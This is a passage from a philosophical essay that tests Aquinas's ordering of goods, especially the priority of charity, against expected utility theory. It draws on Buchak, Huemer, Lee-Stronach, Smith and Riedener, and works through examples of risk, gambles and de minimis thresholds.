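It still loses to B for every p below 1. White can avoid this only if B is impossible, meaning that nobody ever keeps the higher good while losing a lower one. But Aquinas certainly thinks people do, since he mentions citizens who suffer harm to their property and persons for the common good, and friends who accept bodily injury for each other. Conflicts between higher and lower goods may be rare if the goods support each other, but continuity applies to every set of three outcomes, so one conflict is enough to violate it.

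### When money is better than philosophy

Some of Aquinas's rankings have exceptions that lexical priority would not allow. He takes eight reasons from Aristotle for thinking that the contemplative life, devoted to knowing the truth and above all God, is better without qualification than the active life of practical service. But he adds that in a particular case a person should choose the active life because of present needs. He quotes Aristotle's remark that philosophy is better than riches, but riches are better for someone in need. On almsgiving, he holds that spiritual help is better than bodily help, but that we should feed a hungry man before we teach him.

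A starving scholar who gave philosophy lexical priority over money would spend his last coin on a book. An ordinary utility function can represent a more sensible scholar, who values his first loaf of bread at 10, a second loaf at 1, and the book at 5. He buys one loaf and then the book. He may still give philosophy priority, if he buys the bread so that he can live to study. But Aquinas would feed the hungry man whether or not he meant to study afterwards.

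Aquinas also says that a person should use whatever serves an end in the measure that the end requires. The higher good then determines how much of the lower one is worth having, as a headache determines how many aspirin tablets to take. This relation is neither lexical priority nor a trade-off. A scholar needs enough money to eat and study, but beyond that point he has no use for more, so more money does not compete with philosophy.

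Charity itself seems to be different. Aquinas lets need override the ranking of contemplation above action, but he never says that need could justify acting against charity. He quotes Augustine's view that charity can demand that someone leave contemplation to help others. He also gives the example of Saint Paul, who wished to be cut off from Christ for the sake of his fellow Jews. Following Chrysostom, he explains that Paul wanted above all to be with Christ, but was ready to give up even that because doing so would please Christ. On this interpretation, Paul would give up the enjoyment of the highest good out of love for it.

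The texts therefore fit a mixed order best. Charity has priority over everything else, and below it people may weigh goods such as study, money and health against each other according to their needs. In Hausner's theory, we could represent this order by a pair of numbers, one for whether a person keeps charity and one for all the other goods together. But each of these passages compares outcomes that are certain. A single utility function could fit them equally well if it gave the loss of charity a lower number than any combination of other losses, as it did for death in the example with the headaches. That function would satisfy continuity, and it would lead to different choices from the pair only when a person had to decide whether to risk losing charity.

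## What Aquinas says about uncertainty, and what he leaves open

Aquinas never says how large a risk of losing charity, or any other good, a person may take. He could not have given a number, because mathematicians began to calculate probabilities only in the 1650s, almost four hundred years after his death. But he thought people are nearly always unsure how their actions will turn out, and he wrote a good deal about how they should act when they are unsure.

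### Deliberating before a choice

In *Deliberating or Taking Counsel, Which Precedes Choosing*, a question of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that people have to think before they choose because actions involve particular things that may turn out in different ways, and reason cannot judge what to do about them without first inquiring. He calls this inquiry counsel (*consilium*). A person starts from an end and works back to something he can do now. For example, someone who wants to be in Rome by Easter works back to the day he must set out, and from there to buying a horse this week. In counsel, he takes the end for granted and considers only the means, although an end in one inquiry may be a means in another.

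Aquinas advises people to take counsel together, because one person notices circumstances that another misses. He thinks nobody needs to deliberate about how to form letters when writing, or about trifles that hardly help or hinder the end. Medicine and business do need deliberation, because they involve conjecture. One objection is that deliberation would never finish, since something could always get in the way of a plan. Aquinas replies that a possible obstacle is not always present, so people need not always plan how to remove it.

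This advice is mostly about reducing uncertainty before a choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory applies to someone who has found out what she can and still does not know what will happen.

### How sure a judge must be

Judges often have to decide without certainty. In *Whether the evidence of two or three persons suffices?*, Aquinas considers the objection that two witnesses are too few, since in the Bible two witnesses had Naboth unjustly condemned. He replies that any number of witnesses may be wrong, and that human affairs do not allow the certainty of a mathematical proof. A "certitude of probability" is enough, which reaches the truth in most cases and fails in a few. He does not say how many cases count as most.

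In the same article, Aquinas comes close to weighing the harms of different mistakes. If the witnesses on each side are equal in number and standing, he says the judge should generally acquit, because a judge ought to be more inclined to acquit than to condemn. He also defends a rule of Church law that required seventy-two witnesses to condemn a bishop of the Roman Church. One of his reasons is that condemning such a man would damage the Church's authority, and that this is more dangerous than tolerating a sinner whose sins are not notorious.

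A decision theorist would turn this inclination to acquit into a threshold. Suppose condemning an innocent man is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and p is the probability of guilt. The expected loss is 9 × (1 − p) for condemning and p for acquitting, so the judge should condemn only if p is above 0.9. If condemning the innocent is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to two-thirds. Aquinas agrees that the judge should lean toward acquittal, but he gives neither the ratio of the losses nor the threshold.

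### Foresight, caution and hope

Aquinas makes foresight the principal part of prudence, because prudence directs present actions to something still distant. Prudence also requires circumspection, which means checking whether a means suits the circumstances. For example, showing affection is usually a good way to win someone's love, but not if the other person suspects flattery. Finally, prudence requires caution, because good and evil are mixed in practical matters and evil can look like good.

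One objection to caution is that nobody can take precautions against every possible evil. Aquinas replies that people can grasp by reason the evils that happen often, and use caution to avoid them or limit the harm. The evils that happen rarely and by chance are infinite in number, so nobody can guard against them all, but a prudent person can still prepare for surprises in general and so suffer less from them. For example, a household might repair its roof because storms come every winter, and keep some savings for troubles it cannot foresee.

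Aquinas's reason for not guarding against rare evils is that there are too many of them to think of, not that each is too unlikely to matter. This leaves open what to do about a rare evil that someone has thought of, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a particular bridge will collapse.

His account of hope also involves uncertainty but gives no measure of it. In the article on hope, available on the Catholic website New Advent, he says that people hope for a future good that is difficult but possible to obtain. They do not hope for trifles they can have at any time, and they despair of what they cannot get at all. Between these limits, he does not distinguish a patient with a 5 percent chance of recovery from one with an 80 percent chance. Both can hope, but they might have good reason to choose different treatments.

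### Casting lots

Aquinas discussed lotteries in the older sense of drawing lots. He wrote the letter *De Sortibus* (English translation 1963) around 1270. According to the description of a 2021 edition, it answered a question about whether people could use lots to seek God's will in appointing a bishop. Aquinas says that people use lots to divide things up, to find out what they should do, or to learn the future, and that they do so only where their own prudence fails. He writes that it would be ridiculous to draw lots about whether to eat or gather in the crops.

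Aquinas allows people who cannot agree on how to divide something to leave the matter to chance. In the *Summa* question *Of Superstition In Divinations*, he says this is at worst vain, and in the letter he makes the same criticism of dice games. The mathematics of probability later grew out of problems about such games, but Aquinas was more interested in why chance events are unpredictable. If a man digging a grave finds treasure, the digging and the treasure each have a cause, but no natural cause made them coincide, so nobody could have predicted the find from the stars.

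Aquinas also quotes a case from Augustine. You have something to give away that you cannot divide, and two people come to you who are equal in need and in every other claim. Augustine says that you could do nothing more just than draw lots. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a similar example, from Mark Machina, against expected utility theory. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either. The expected utility of the toss is

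½ × u(Abbie gets the treat) + ½ × u(Ben gets the treat).

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers in it, so no utility function over these two outcomes makes the toss best.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a better outcome than "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him". Aquinas could readily accept this, since he holds that circumstances help make an action good or bad. But the mother then prefers the toss because it is fair, so her preference does not show how she would act when a gamble offers only a better or worse result.

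### The same ranking, different gambles

Ruth and Helen are sisters and doctors who run a small clinic together. They have the same end, to care for the sick, and they rank three outcomes in the same order:

- A: they open a hospital in a district that has none.
- B: they keep the clinic.
- C: they have neither.

They would have to sell the clinic to pay for the hospital, and if the project failed they would be left with C. Ruth is indifferent between keeping the clinic and a 30 percent chance of the hospital, while Helen is indifferent at 80 percent. If we assign the hospital (A) a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, the standard gamble gives the clinic a utility of 0.3 for Ruth and 0.8 for Helen.

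Suppose the project has an even chance of success. Its expected utility is 0.5 for both sisters, so Ruth wants to sell the clinic and Helen wants to keep it.

Aquinas could advise them to talk to people who have built hospitals and to guard against the common causes of failure. If the chance of success is still 50 percent after that, their ranking does not determine which option they should choose, because any utility for the clinic between 0 and 1 fits the order A, B, C.

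It also would not be enough to know how much good each outcome would do, because people who agree about that may still accept different gambles, as Anna and her brother did.

### Two reasons for being cautious

Helen might be cautious because she thinks the clinic does nearly as much good as a hospital would. Or she might think a hospital would do far more good but be unwilling to gamble with the care her patients already have. Either way, her utility for the clinic is 0.8, with her attitude to risk built into the number.

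In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that these reasons are different and that a theory of rational choice should represent them separately. In her example, Alice and Bob each prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can represent their preferences only by assigning the second $50 less utility than the first for both of them, which misdescribes Bob.

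Buchak therefore adds a risk function, r, which shows how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Bob might have r(p) = p², so that he gives an even chance of improvement a weight of only a quarter. If each dollar is worth the same to him, the coin toss is worth $25, so he takes the sure $50.

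If Helen's risk function is r(p) = p², her indifference at 80 percent means that the clinic has a utility of 0.8², or 0.64. If she instead gives an 80 percent chance a weight of only 0.3, the clinic has a utility of 0.3, as it does for Ruth, and the sisters would agree about how good each outcome is and differ only about risk. We would have to look at more of Helen's choices to know which description is right, because this single indifference fits both.

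The difference can appear in Allais-type choices. Buchak describes Maurice, who chooses first between L₁ and L₂, then between L₃ and L₄. The table assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million, and 2 to $5 million. L₃ has three outcomes. Its risk-weighted sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility to each better outcome in turn, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

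| Option | What it offers | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| L₂ | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L₃ | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L₄ | $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

Maurice chooses L₁ and then L₄, as most people do. Choosing L₁ lowers his chance of winning only slightly and offers a much larger prize, but choosing L₃ would mean giving up a certainty. In both cases, the option he chooses has the higher risk-weighted value.

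No assignment of utilities makes Maurice's choices consistent with expected utility theory. L₁ has a higher expected utility than L₂ only if 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and L₄ has a higher expected utility than L₃ only if that sum is less than 0.11 × u($1 million). Like the people who switch in the version with numbered tickets, Maurice violates independence, so Buchak's theory has to give up that axiom to allow his choices.

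Some defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes more fully here too. If Maurice took L₃ and won nothing, he would also regret passing up a certain million, which makes that outcome worse than winning nothing without regret. This may be true of Maurice, but Helen could be cautious without expecting to feel regret.

Buchak also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which suggests that the shape of a utility function cannot explain ordinary caution. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

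In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that Buchak's theory makes less difference than it seems to. If rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, as many theorists assume, the theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. For example, Bob values a single coin toss at only $25. But a thousand tosses will almost certainly pay between $45,000 and $55,000 in total, so the series, judged as one gamble, is worth at least about $44,900 to him.

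A person who lives for one ultimate end seems likely to judge choices as parts of a whole life, so Thoma's argument may apply to the kind of will Aquinas describes. But the argument would not settle the sisters' disagreement, because they can sell the clinic only once, and two people who both maximize expected utility can still give it utilities of 0.3 and 0.8.

### Could a Thomist fill the gap?

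A Thomist might say that people should maximize the probability of attaining their end, that prudence should decide each case, or that human nature determines the right attitude to risk. Published Thomist defenses of these answers are hard to find. Alexander Pruss writes about both human nature and decision theory, so his work would be a natural place to look for a defense of the third.

Maximizing the probability of attaining an end is the same as assigning a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure. This works well for an end that is either attained or missed, such as passing an examination, but the sisters' end comes in degrees. If only the hospital counts as success, the clinic gets 0, and they should sell it even for a 1 percent chance of the hospital. If the clinic also counts as success, it gets 1, and they should refuse even a 99 percent chance. The rule replaces 0.3 and 0.8 with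 0 and 1, and the sisters would need some further reason to choose between them.

Leaving the matter to prudence is closer to how Aquinas writes, since he expects prudence to deal with particular and uncertain things. In *St. Thomas on Prudence and the Moral Virtues*, Freddoso explains that prudence guides courage and self-control to a mean that depends on a person's temperament. Some people have no interest in cheese puffs, he writes, while others cannot eat one without finishing the bag and need a strict limit. Similarly, some people are naturally brave in the face of physical danger, while others have to overcome strong fear before any new adventure. Ruth and Helen might therefore need opposite advice. If Ruth is rash, she should distrust her eagerness to sell, and if Helen is timid, she should distrust her wish to stay.

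This helps them correct for their faults, but it does not tell them what the right choice is or how two people without such faults should decide. Aquinas could say that prudence rules out rashness and cowardice and permits any choice between them. Buchak similarly thinks that rationality permits a range of attitudes to risk. Her theory also fits Aquinas's account of prudence because she treats an attitude to risk as a way of pursuing the things one wants, distinct from both beliefs and desires. For Aquinas, that would make it a matter for prudence, which deals with means. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function instead combines attitudes to risk with the value of the outcomes.

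If a prudent woman's separate judgments happen to satisfy the four axioms, she could use the resulting utility function to check that her choices are consistent or to work out a complicated case from simpler ones.

The appeal to human nature might begin with the natural inclinations Aquinas finds in people. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, lists these as inclinations to stay alive, to have and bring up children, and to know the truth about God. Someone with children to bring up has good reason to avoid ruin. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who repeatedly puts all his money into start-ups, each with a 20 percent chance of paying back ten times the investment and an 80 percent chance of losing it. Each investment doubles his money on average, but he has only about a one in ten million chance of having anything left after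 ten rounds.

Human beings should not live like that investor, but both sisters could refuse such investments, so this doesn't show whether the clinic should count as 0.3 or 0.8. Human nature may also not require everyone to have the same attitude to risk. Aquinas holds that the duty to have children belongs to the human race as a whole, so some people may remain celibate. Similarly, a community might do best with a few people who found new hospitals and many who keep the existing clinics open.

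### Risking the whole human race

Riedener asks how much Christians who accept Aquinas's premises should do to prevent human extinction. He focuses on human-caused extinction, for example through nuclear weapons, biotechnology or artificial intelligence. On a utilitarian view, the number of possible future lives determines the answer. If humanity could survive for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living a hundred years, there would be 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of this by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain.

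His Thomist arguments do not depend on such sums. The human race as a whole has a duty to continue, so causing its own extinction would be a complete and irreversible failure to attain its natural end. It would also be a form of pride, because Aquinas reserves decisions over life and death to God, and a species that died from its own inventions would have overestimated its power to control them. Finally, human beings are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, so the world would lose a kind of value that nothing else in it has.

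These are reasons to think extinction would be very bad, but people who develop a dangerous technology only risk causing it. Riedener uses the doctrine of double effect to argue from the badness of extinction to a duty to reduce the risk. The doctrine says that a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees but does not intend, such as killing an attacker in self-defense. Aquinas requires the act to be in proportion to its end. Riedener takes this to mean weighing the expected goodness of what the person intends against the expected badness of the harm, and asking whether she could secure the good without the harm.

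Riedener acknowledges that Aquinas does not discuss uncertainty when he explains the doctrine. Elsewhere, Aquinas says that unforeseen consequences make an action better or worse if they follow in most cases, but not if they follow by accident and rarely. Riedener answers that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it would kill someone below only 5 percent of the time. He concludes that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and that today we would interpret the doctrine using that concept "or some related one".

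The stone-throwing case may be less of a problem for Aquinas than Riedener suggests. Aquinas's remark about rare consequences applies only to consequences that a person has not foreseen. Riedener thinks that by "foreseen" Aquinas means known for certain, but someone who looks over the edge and sees a path has foreseen that a stone might hit a walker. Aquinas also says, as Riedener notes, that a person who kills unintentionally without having taken due care is in a sense guilty of homicide. So Aquinas can condemn the stone thrower without a concept of expected value, though he cannot say how small the risk must be for throwing stones to be acceptable.

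Some of Riedener's conclusions do not need expected values either. If two ways of developing a technology bring the same benefits and one is less likely to end in extinction, people should choose the safer one. Ruth and Helen would agree on that despite their different attitudes to risk. Riedener thinks that many measures are like this, including research on the risks and international safety agreements, because they would sacrifice little of the good the technologies promise.

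He also argues that Christians should reduce the risk even if this leaves them much less to spend on helping people in need, because he regards avoiding extinction as part of a strict duty not to do harm, which nobody can set aside by doing enough good elsewhere. But by his account of double effect, whether accepting a risk breaks that duty depends on what people gain by it. Suppose a new technology would cure many diseases but carried a one in ten thousand chance of extinction that no precaution could remove. Two people who accept all of Riedener's arguments could still disagree about whether to develop it, just as Ruth and Helen disagree about the hospital.

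## Small risks to the highest good

Ruth and Helen would each give up the clinic for a large enough chance of the hospital, though they disagree about how large. A person who gives one good lexical priority has no such exchange rate between it and lesser goods. If nothing makes up for the loss of charity, then even a tiny chance of losing it seems to outweigh every lesser good, and almost any action might lead to a grave sin.

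In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that this makes lexical priority unworkable. He builds on a 2006 paper by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith about absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on punishing innocent people. Huemer extends their argument to every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. His examples include Cardinal Newman's belief that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

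### Three ways to treat the risk

Clare puts charity before everything else. A cousin has invited her to a wedding, and she would love to go. But her brother will be there, and they have fallen out over their father's will. There is a small chance that they will quarrel and that she will deliberately tell a lie that ruins him. That would be a mortal sin, and she would lose charity. On Huemer's argument, she has three possible policies.

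Clare might refuse to take any risk of grave sin. Taken literally, this rule forbids everything she could do, since she could also sin gravely at home. Huemer makes the same point about promises. Any action might break a forgotten promise, so someone who must never risk breaking one is not allowed to do anything. Under a milder rule, Clare must choose whatever carries the least risk. If the chance of a grave sin is two in a million at the wedding and one in a million at home, she must stay home, however happy the wedding would make her. Stefánsson similarly argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that public policies that put avoiding catastrophe before every other aim risk paralysis or cyclical choices.

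Clare might instead give charity priority only when she is certain to lose it. She could then go to the wedding, but she could also accept a 99 percent chance of grave sin for a large enough pleasure. Huemer thinks almost nothing is certain, so this priority would hardly ever affect a choice.

The remaining policy is to set a threshold. Suppose Clare allows lesser goods to justify a risk below 5 percent, but no higher. The wedding carries a 4 percent risk, so she may go. A second cousin then invites her to another wedding, where she runs a separate 4 percent risk. Her chance of sinning gravely at one or both is

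1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784.

She may go to either wedding, but going to both carries a risk of 7.84 percent, which is over the limit.

Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The principle applies to Clare because her risk at each wedding is the same whether or not she attends the other. It would not apply to a bomb disposal officer who could defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting one wire would change what happens when she cuts the other.

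Smaller risks only postpone the problem. If Clare does something every day that carries a one in ten thousand chance of grave sin, her total risk passes 5 percent on day 513.

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If the certain loss of a good has some finite weight W, then a chance p of losing it has weight p × W, as with any other risk in expected utility theory, and a person can compare that with what she stands to gain.

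### Adding up the risks

One reply is that the threshold applies to the combined risk of everything a person does. Clare may go to either wedding but not both, because the first takes up most of the risk she is allowed. This makes the policy consistent but hard to live by, since going to one wedding at thirty may mean she has to refuse harmless invitations for the rest of her life. Huemer describes a juror who has already voted to convict someone with a 4 percent chance of being innocent. In his next trial, he might need to be 99 percent sure of guilt, while the juror beside him needs only 95 percent.

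Another reply limits the risk that anyone may impose on each person. A court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but any particular innocent person faces only a small chance of it. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10 percent per person, he may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10 percent, but he may not shoot the man. The reply also would not help Clare, because every risk she takes with her charity falls on the same person.

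### Limiting the priority to what a person intends

The doctrine of double effect seems to allow an absolute prohibition without forbidding nearly everything. If the rule is never to *intend* harm to the innocent, people can always follow it while accepting some risk of unintended harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory can know that he is not trying to kill civilians, even if he does not know whether he will.

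Huemer doubts that anyone can be completely sure of his own intentions, since he may have unconscious ones. A defender could answer by limiting the rule to conscious intentions. Huemer's more serious objection concerns people who are only probably guilty. A judge who sentences a man to death certainly intends to harm him, and there is some chance that the man is innocent. The three policies also apply to the question of how large a chance is permissible.

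A defender of the doctrine might say that the judge intends to harm this man, but not to harm an innocent man. Huemer replies that a terror bomber could use the same excuse. He bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, and his plan would work equally well if everyone in the city were a soldier, so his victims' innocence is not part of his intention. The doctrine can condemn him only if it forbids harming people he has good reason to believe are innocent. We then have to ask how good the reason must be.

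Aquinas answers the case of the judge without appealing to probability. He imagines a judge who knows privately that the accused is innocent, while false witnesses say otherwise. The judge must question the witnesses closely and, if that fails, refer the case to a higher court. If he can do neither, he does not sin by giving sentence according to the evidence, because the witnesses, not he, put the innocent man to death. The judge is *certain* that the man is innocent, so no threshold of probability could explain why he may pass sentence. Aquinas asks what the judge does in his office and whether he does it justly.

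This also suggests a reply to Huemer's claim that Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, would have to close the courts. If courts are right in 99.9 percent of a million convictions, they punish a thousand innocent people. But a judge can know that some of the people he has sentenced are innocent without having sentenced anyone he knew to be innocent. Similarly, every chain of ends can stop somewhere without all chains stopping at the same place. Huemer thinks it would still be wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish innocent people, but that needs a further argument.

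Aquinas's own view of unintended killing is less clear. The doctrine of double effect goes back to his article on self-defense, but interpreters disagree about whether he states it there. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas considers it unlawful to cause the deaths of innocent people if those deaths are foreseen or foreseeable, even if they are unintended. If Weiss is right, a defender of absolute prohibitions cannot rely on Aquinas to excuse the pilot.

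Clare's case differs from the pilot's because he may kill civilians simply by carrying out his plan, whereas she would sin gravely only if she made a new choice at the wedding.

### Leaving small risks out

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends lexical priority by combining lists of utilities, like those in Hausner's theory, with a rule for ignoring small risks. His example is an official who sets a speed limit and gives pedestrians' safety priority over passengers' enjoyment of a faster ride. She thinks a higher limit would make pedestrians more careful. No harm follows if they are careful, but a higher limit would do far more harm if they were careless.

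| Choice | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Loss of safety if they are | Expected loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | 1000 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 |

If she counts every risk, she must keep the present limit, however much the passengers would gain from a higher one. Lee-Stronach suggests that she ignore any possibility whose odds relative to the most likely alternative are below some ratio, such as 1 to 99. Carelessness under the higher limit has odds of 1 to 999, so she ignores it. The expected loss from raising the limit is then 0, so she raises it.

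He lets the ratio vary by situation, and says officials should use whichever one would produce the most expected moral value if they followed it as a rule. Because they have limited time and make mistakes, they may protect more lives by ignoring far-fetched dangers than by trying to consider them all. This justifies not looking for tiny risks, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore them once an official has the numbers, because comparing 1 with 0.9 takes almost no time.

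Lee-Stronach responds to the problem of paired acts by saying that people must first decide what they care about. An official might want to protect particular groups, such as children who play outside at weekends, or to reduce the chance that anyone dies at any time. Once she decides, she can describe the possibilities in one way and get one answer. Clare would have to decide whether she cares about each occasion or her life as a whole. If she cares about keeping charity throughout her life, she has to add up the risks from all the weddings, which again gives her a lifetime allowance.

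Ignoring risks below a fixed probability also conflicts with independence. Suppose Clare, who ignores risks below 5 percent, prefers a wedding with a 1 percent risk of losing charity to a safe evening at home. Now add to each option a 10 percent chance that she loses charity in some other way first. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 at the wedding and 0.1 at home. Both figures are above her limit, so she must take the smaller risk and stay home. Her preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same outcome in the same proportion.

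*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism using ordinary expected utility. One way to do this is to cap the total value of lesser goods, as in the example where no number of headaches was as bad as a death. Suppose losing charity lowers Clare's utility by 1, and all her lesser goods together can never add more than 0.05. Then no pleasure could justify more than a 5 percent risk of losing charity. If one wedding is worth 0.045, it justifies a 4 percent risk. Both weddings together are worth at most 0.05, which does not justify the combined risk of 7.84 percent, so she should go to only one.

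This satisfies all four axioms. It also escapes Huemer's paradox, because whether the second wedding is worth attending now depends on whether Clare attends the first. But it doesn't explain why the second should be worth so little merely because she has been to another. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, addresses a similar question by saying that doing good may lose some or all of its worth when a person does wrong to achieve it. That is a good reason to discount happiness that depends on torturing a child, but it does not apply to Clare, who has done nothing wrong by going to the first wedding.

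### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith accepts Lee-Stronach's aim but thinks probability is the wrong test for deciding what to ignore. He imagines ten million pills that look alike, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Suppose you are deciding whether to give one to a friend with a headache, and you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, so you must consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so you may ignore them all. If every pill, poisoned or not, is a separate outcome, they all fall below the limit and you have nothing left to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach uses odds, so he always keeps the most likely outcome and avoids this last result, but what he ignores can still depend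 on how finely he divides the outcomes.

Smith developed his alternative in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) and applied it to lexical priority in 2025. On his view, people may ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Suppose you drive to the pharmacy sober, in a car in good condition. If you killed someone on the way, there would have to be an explanation, such as brake failure. If you picked a poisoned pill at random from the pile, there would be nothing to explain, because you had to pick some pill. You may therefore ignore the risk of the accident but not the risk of the poison, even if the two are equally improbable.

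Degrees of abnormality do not add up as probabilities do. If ab(X) is the degree of abnormality of X, then

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

Dividing "a poisoned pill" into ten outcomes therefore does not make poisoning easier to ignore. The rule also covers Clare's two weddings. If she and her brother have been polite for years, a ruinous quarrel at either wedding would need a special explanation. A quarrel at one wedding or the other would need at least as much explanation as the less abnormal of the two quarrels, so if she may ignore each risk separately, she may ignore them together. If they quarrel whenever they meet, she may ignore neither.

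The same rule has a troubling consequence when a small risk is repeated many times. Suppose a taxi company makes a hundred million journeys, each with a one in ten million chance of a fatal accident. The chance of at least one fatal accident is more than 99.99 percent. But if such an accident would be abnormal on every journey, then "at least one accident" is just as abnormal, and the rule allows the company to ignore it. Smith admits that his theory can allow people to ignore a very probable outcome, and leaves the problem for later work. He notes that they could set a stricter limit when the stakes are high, and that his theory permits them to ignore such outcomes but doesn't require it.

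Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) reject every rule for ignoring small risks. They argue that such rules either require people to ignore things they should not, such as someone's certain death, or are too hard for ordinary people to use. They have since made three objections to Smith's theory, and Smith replies to each in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

They first object that people who ignore abnormal outcomes may choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose Clare can choose between two equally good seats, one of them beside her brother. If she ignores the risk of a quarrel, she has no reason to avoid that seat. Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which takes every risk into account. But this works only for exact ties. If the seat beside her brother has a slightly better view, she may still take it, and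 the view then matters more to her choice than her highest good does.

The other objections are that people might ignore dangers they could easily prevent, and even the worst dangers of all. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms at first. Smith replies that abnormality depends on a person's evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite can ignore the disease when booking a holiday, but someone who finds a bite can't. He also thinks people should sometimes be free to ignore even the worst outcomes. On the way to the grocery store, you might hit a car carrying a diplomat who would have prevented a nuclear war. If you had to take that into account, it could outweigh prices and distance when you choose where to shop.

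### Which reply fits Aquinas

Smith's account is close to what Aquinas says about accidents. Aquinas excuses a man whose lawful and careful act happens to kill someone, and chance events like the treasure in the grave need a special explanation. By what follows "in the majority of cases", Aquinas seems to mean what follows most often. But McFadden, in an essay on responsibility for the effects of one's acts, argues that for Aquinas some effects belong to an act by its nature even if they do not usually follow from it.

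Aquinas and Smith disagree about risks that a person has thought of. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that a man who foresees that many evils *may* follow from his act, and does it anyway, shows a more disordered will. Smith would let Clare ignore the possibility of an abnormal quarrel even after she has thought of it. Aquinas would expect her to ask whether she has good enough reason to go, and to take precautions, such as asking for a seat away from her brother.

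Aquinas also forbids certain kinds of act, rather than telling people to keep the number of bad outcomes low. Jackson and Michael Smith had this sort of absolutism in mind when they wrote about "Kant and the Catholic tradition". Lee-Stronach proves that a theory that bans acts in this way, without comparing them with the alternatives, cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
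- It absolutely forbids some acts that only might break the ban.
- It permits some other acts that might break it.
- It judges the same conduct alike, whether we describe it as one act or as several.

Aquinas can best avoid this result by giving up the condition that some merely risky acts are absolutely forbidden. A ban on ruinous lies would then forbid Clare to tell one, but not to go where she might be tempted to. Some risks would still be wrong to take, but this would depend on what prudence and the duty of care require in the circumstances. This amounts to Huemer's policy of giving charity priority only when its loss is certain. He thought the policy would almost never apply, but it applies more often than he allows, because Clare can usually know that she is telling a lie, even if she can never be sure how a wedding will turn out.

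If prudence lets Clare trade small risks for other goods at some steady rate, her choices about weddings can satisfy all four axioms. The conflict with expected utility comes when she could sin now to avoid sinning later. Suppose one ruinous lie tonight would drive her brother away for good. If she does not tell it, she has an even chance of telling four such lies over the coming years. The expected number of lies is 1 if she lies tonight and 2 if she does not, so lying has the higher expected utility under a function that counts every such lie as equally bad, but Aquinas forbids it.

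No fixed set of numbers for Clare's outcomes would represent her choices both tonight and next year. The lie she is choosing tonight would need a much lower number than one she may tell next year, but when she is tempted again next year, the lie she is then choosing would need the lower number. If no benefit could justify lying tonight, then no finite number is low enough even for tonight, and continuity fails as well.

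Smith's theory departs from expected utility at a different point. With the pills, no chance of poison is small enough to accept to cure a headache, which breaks continuity. People who follow his theory may also choose differently between two options that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, yet they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Defenders of continuity say that crossing the street is exactly such a gamble. Smith answers that a death on a quiet street would need a special explanation, unlike a death in a lottery. If he is right, how a risk arises matters as well as its size, contrary to von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that only the overall chances count.

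## Free choice and goods that are not ranked against each other

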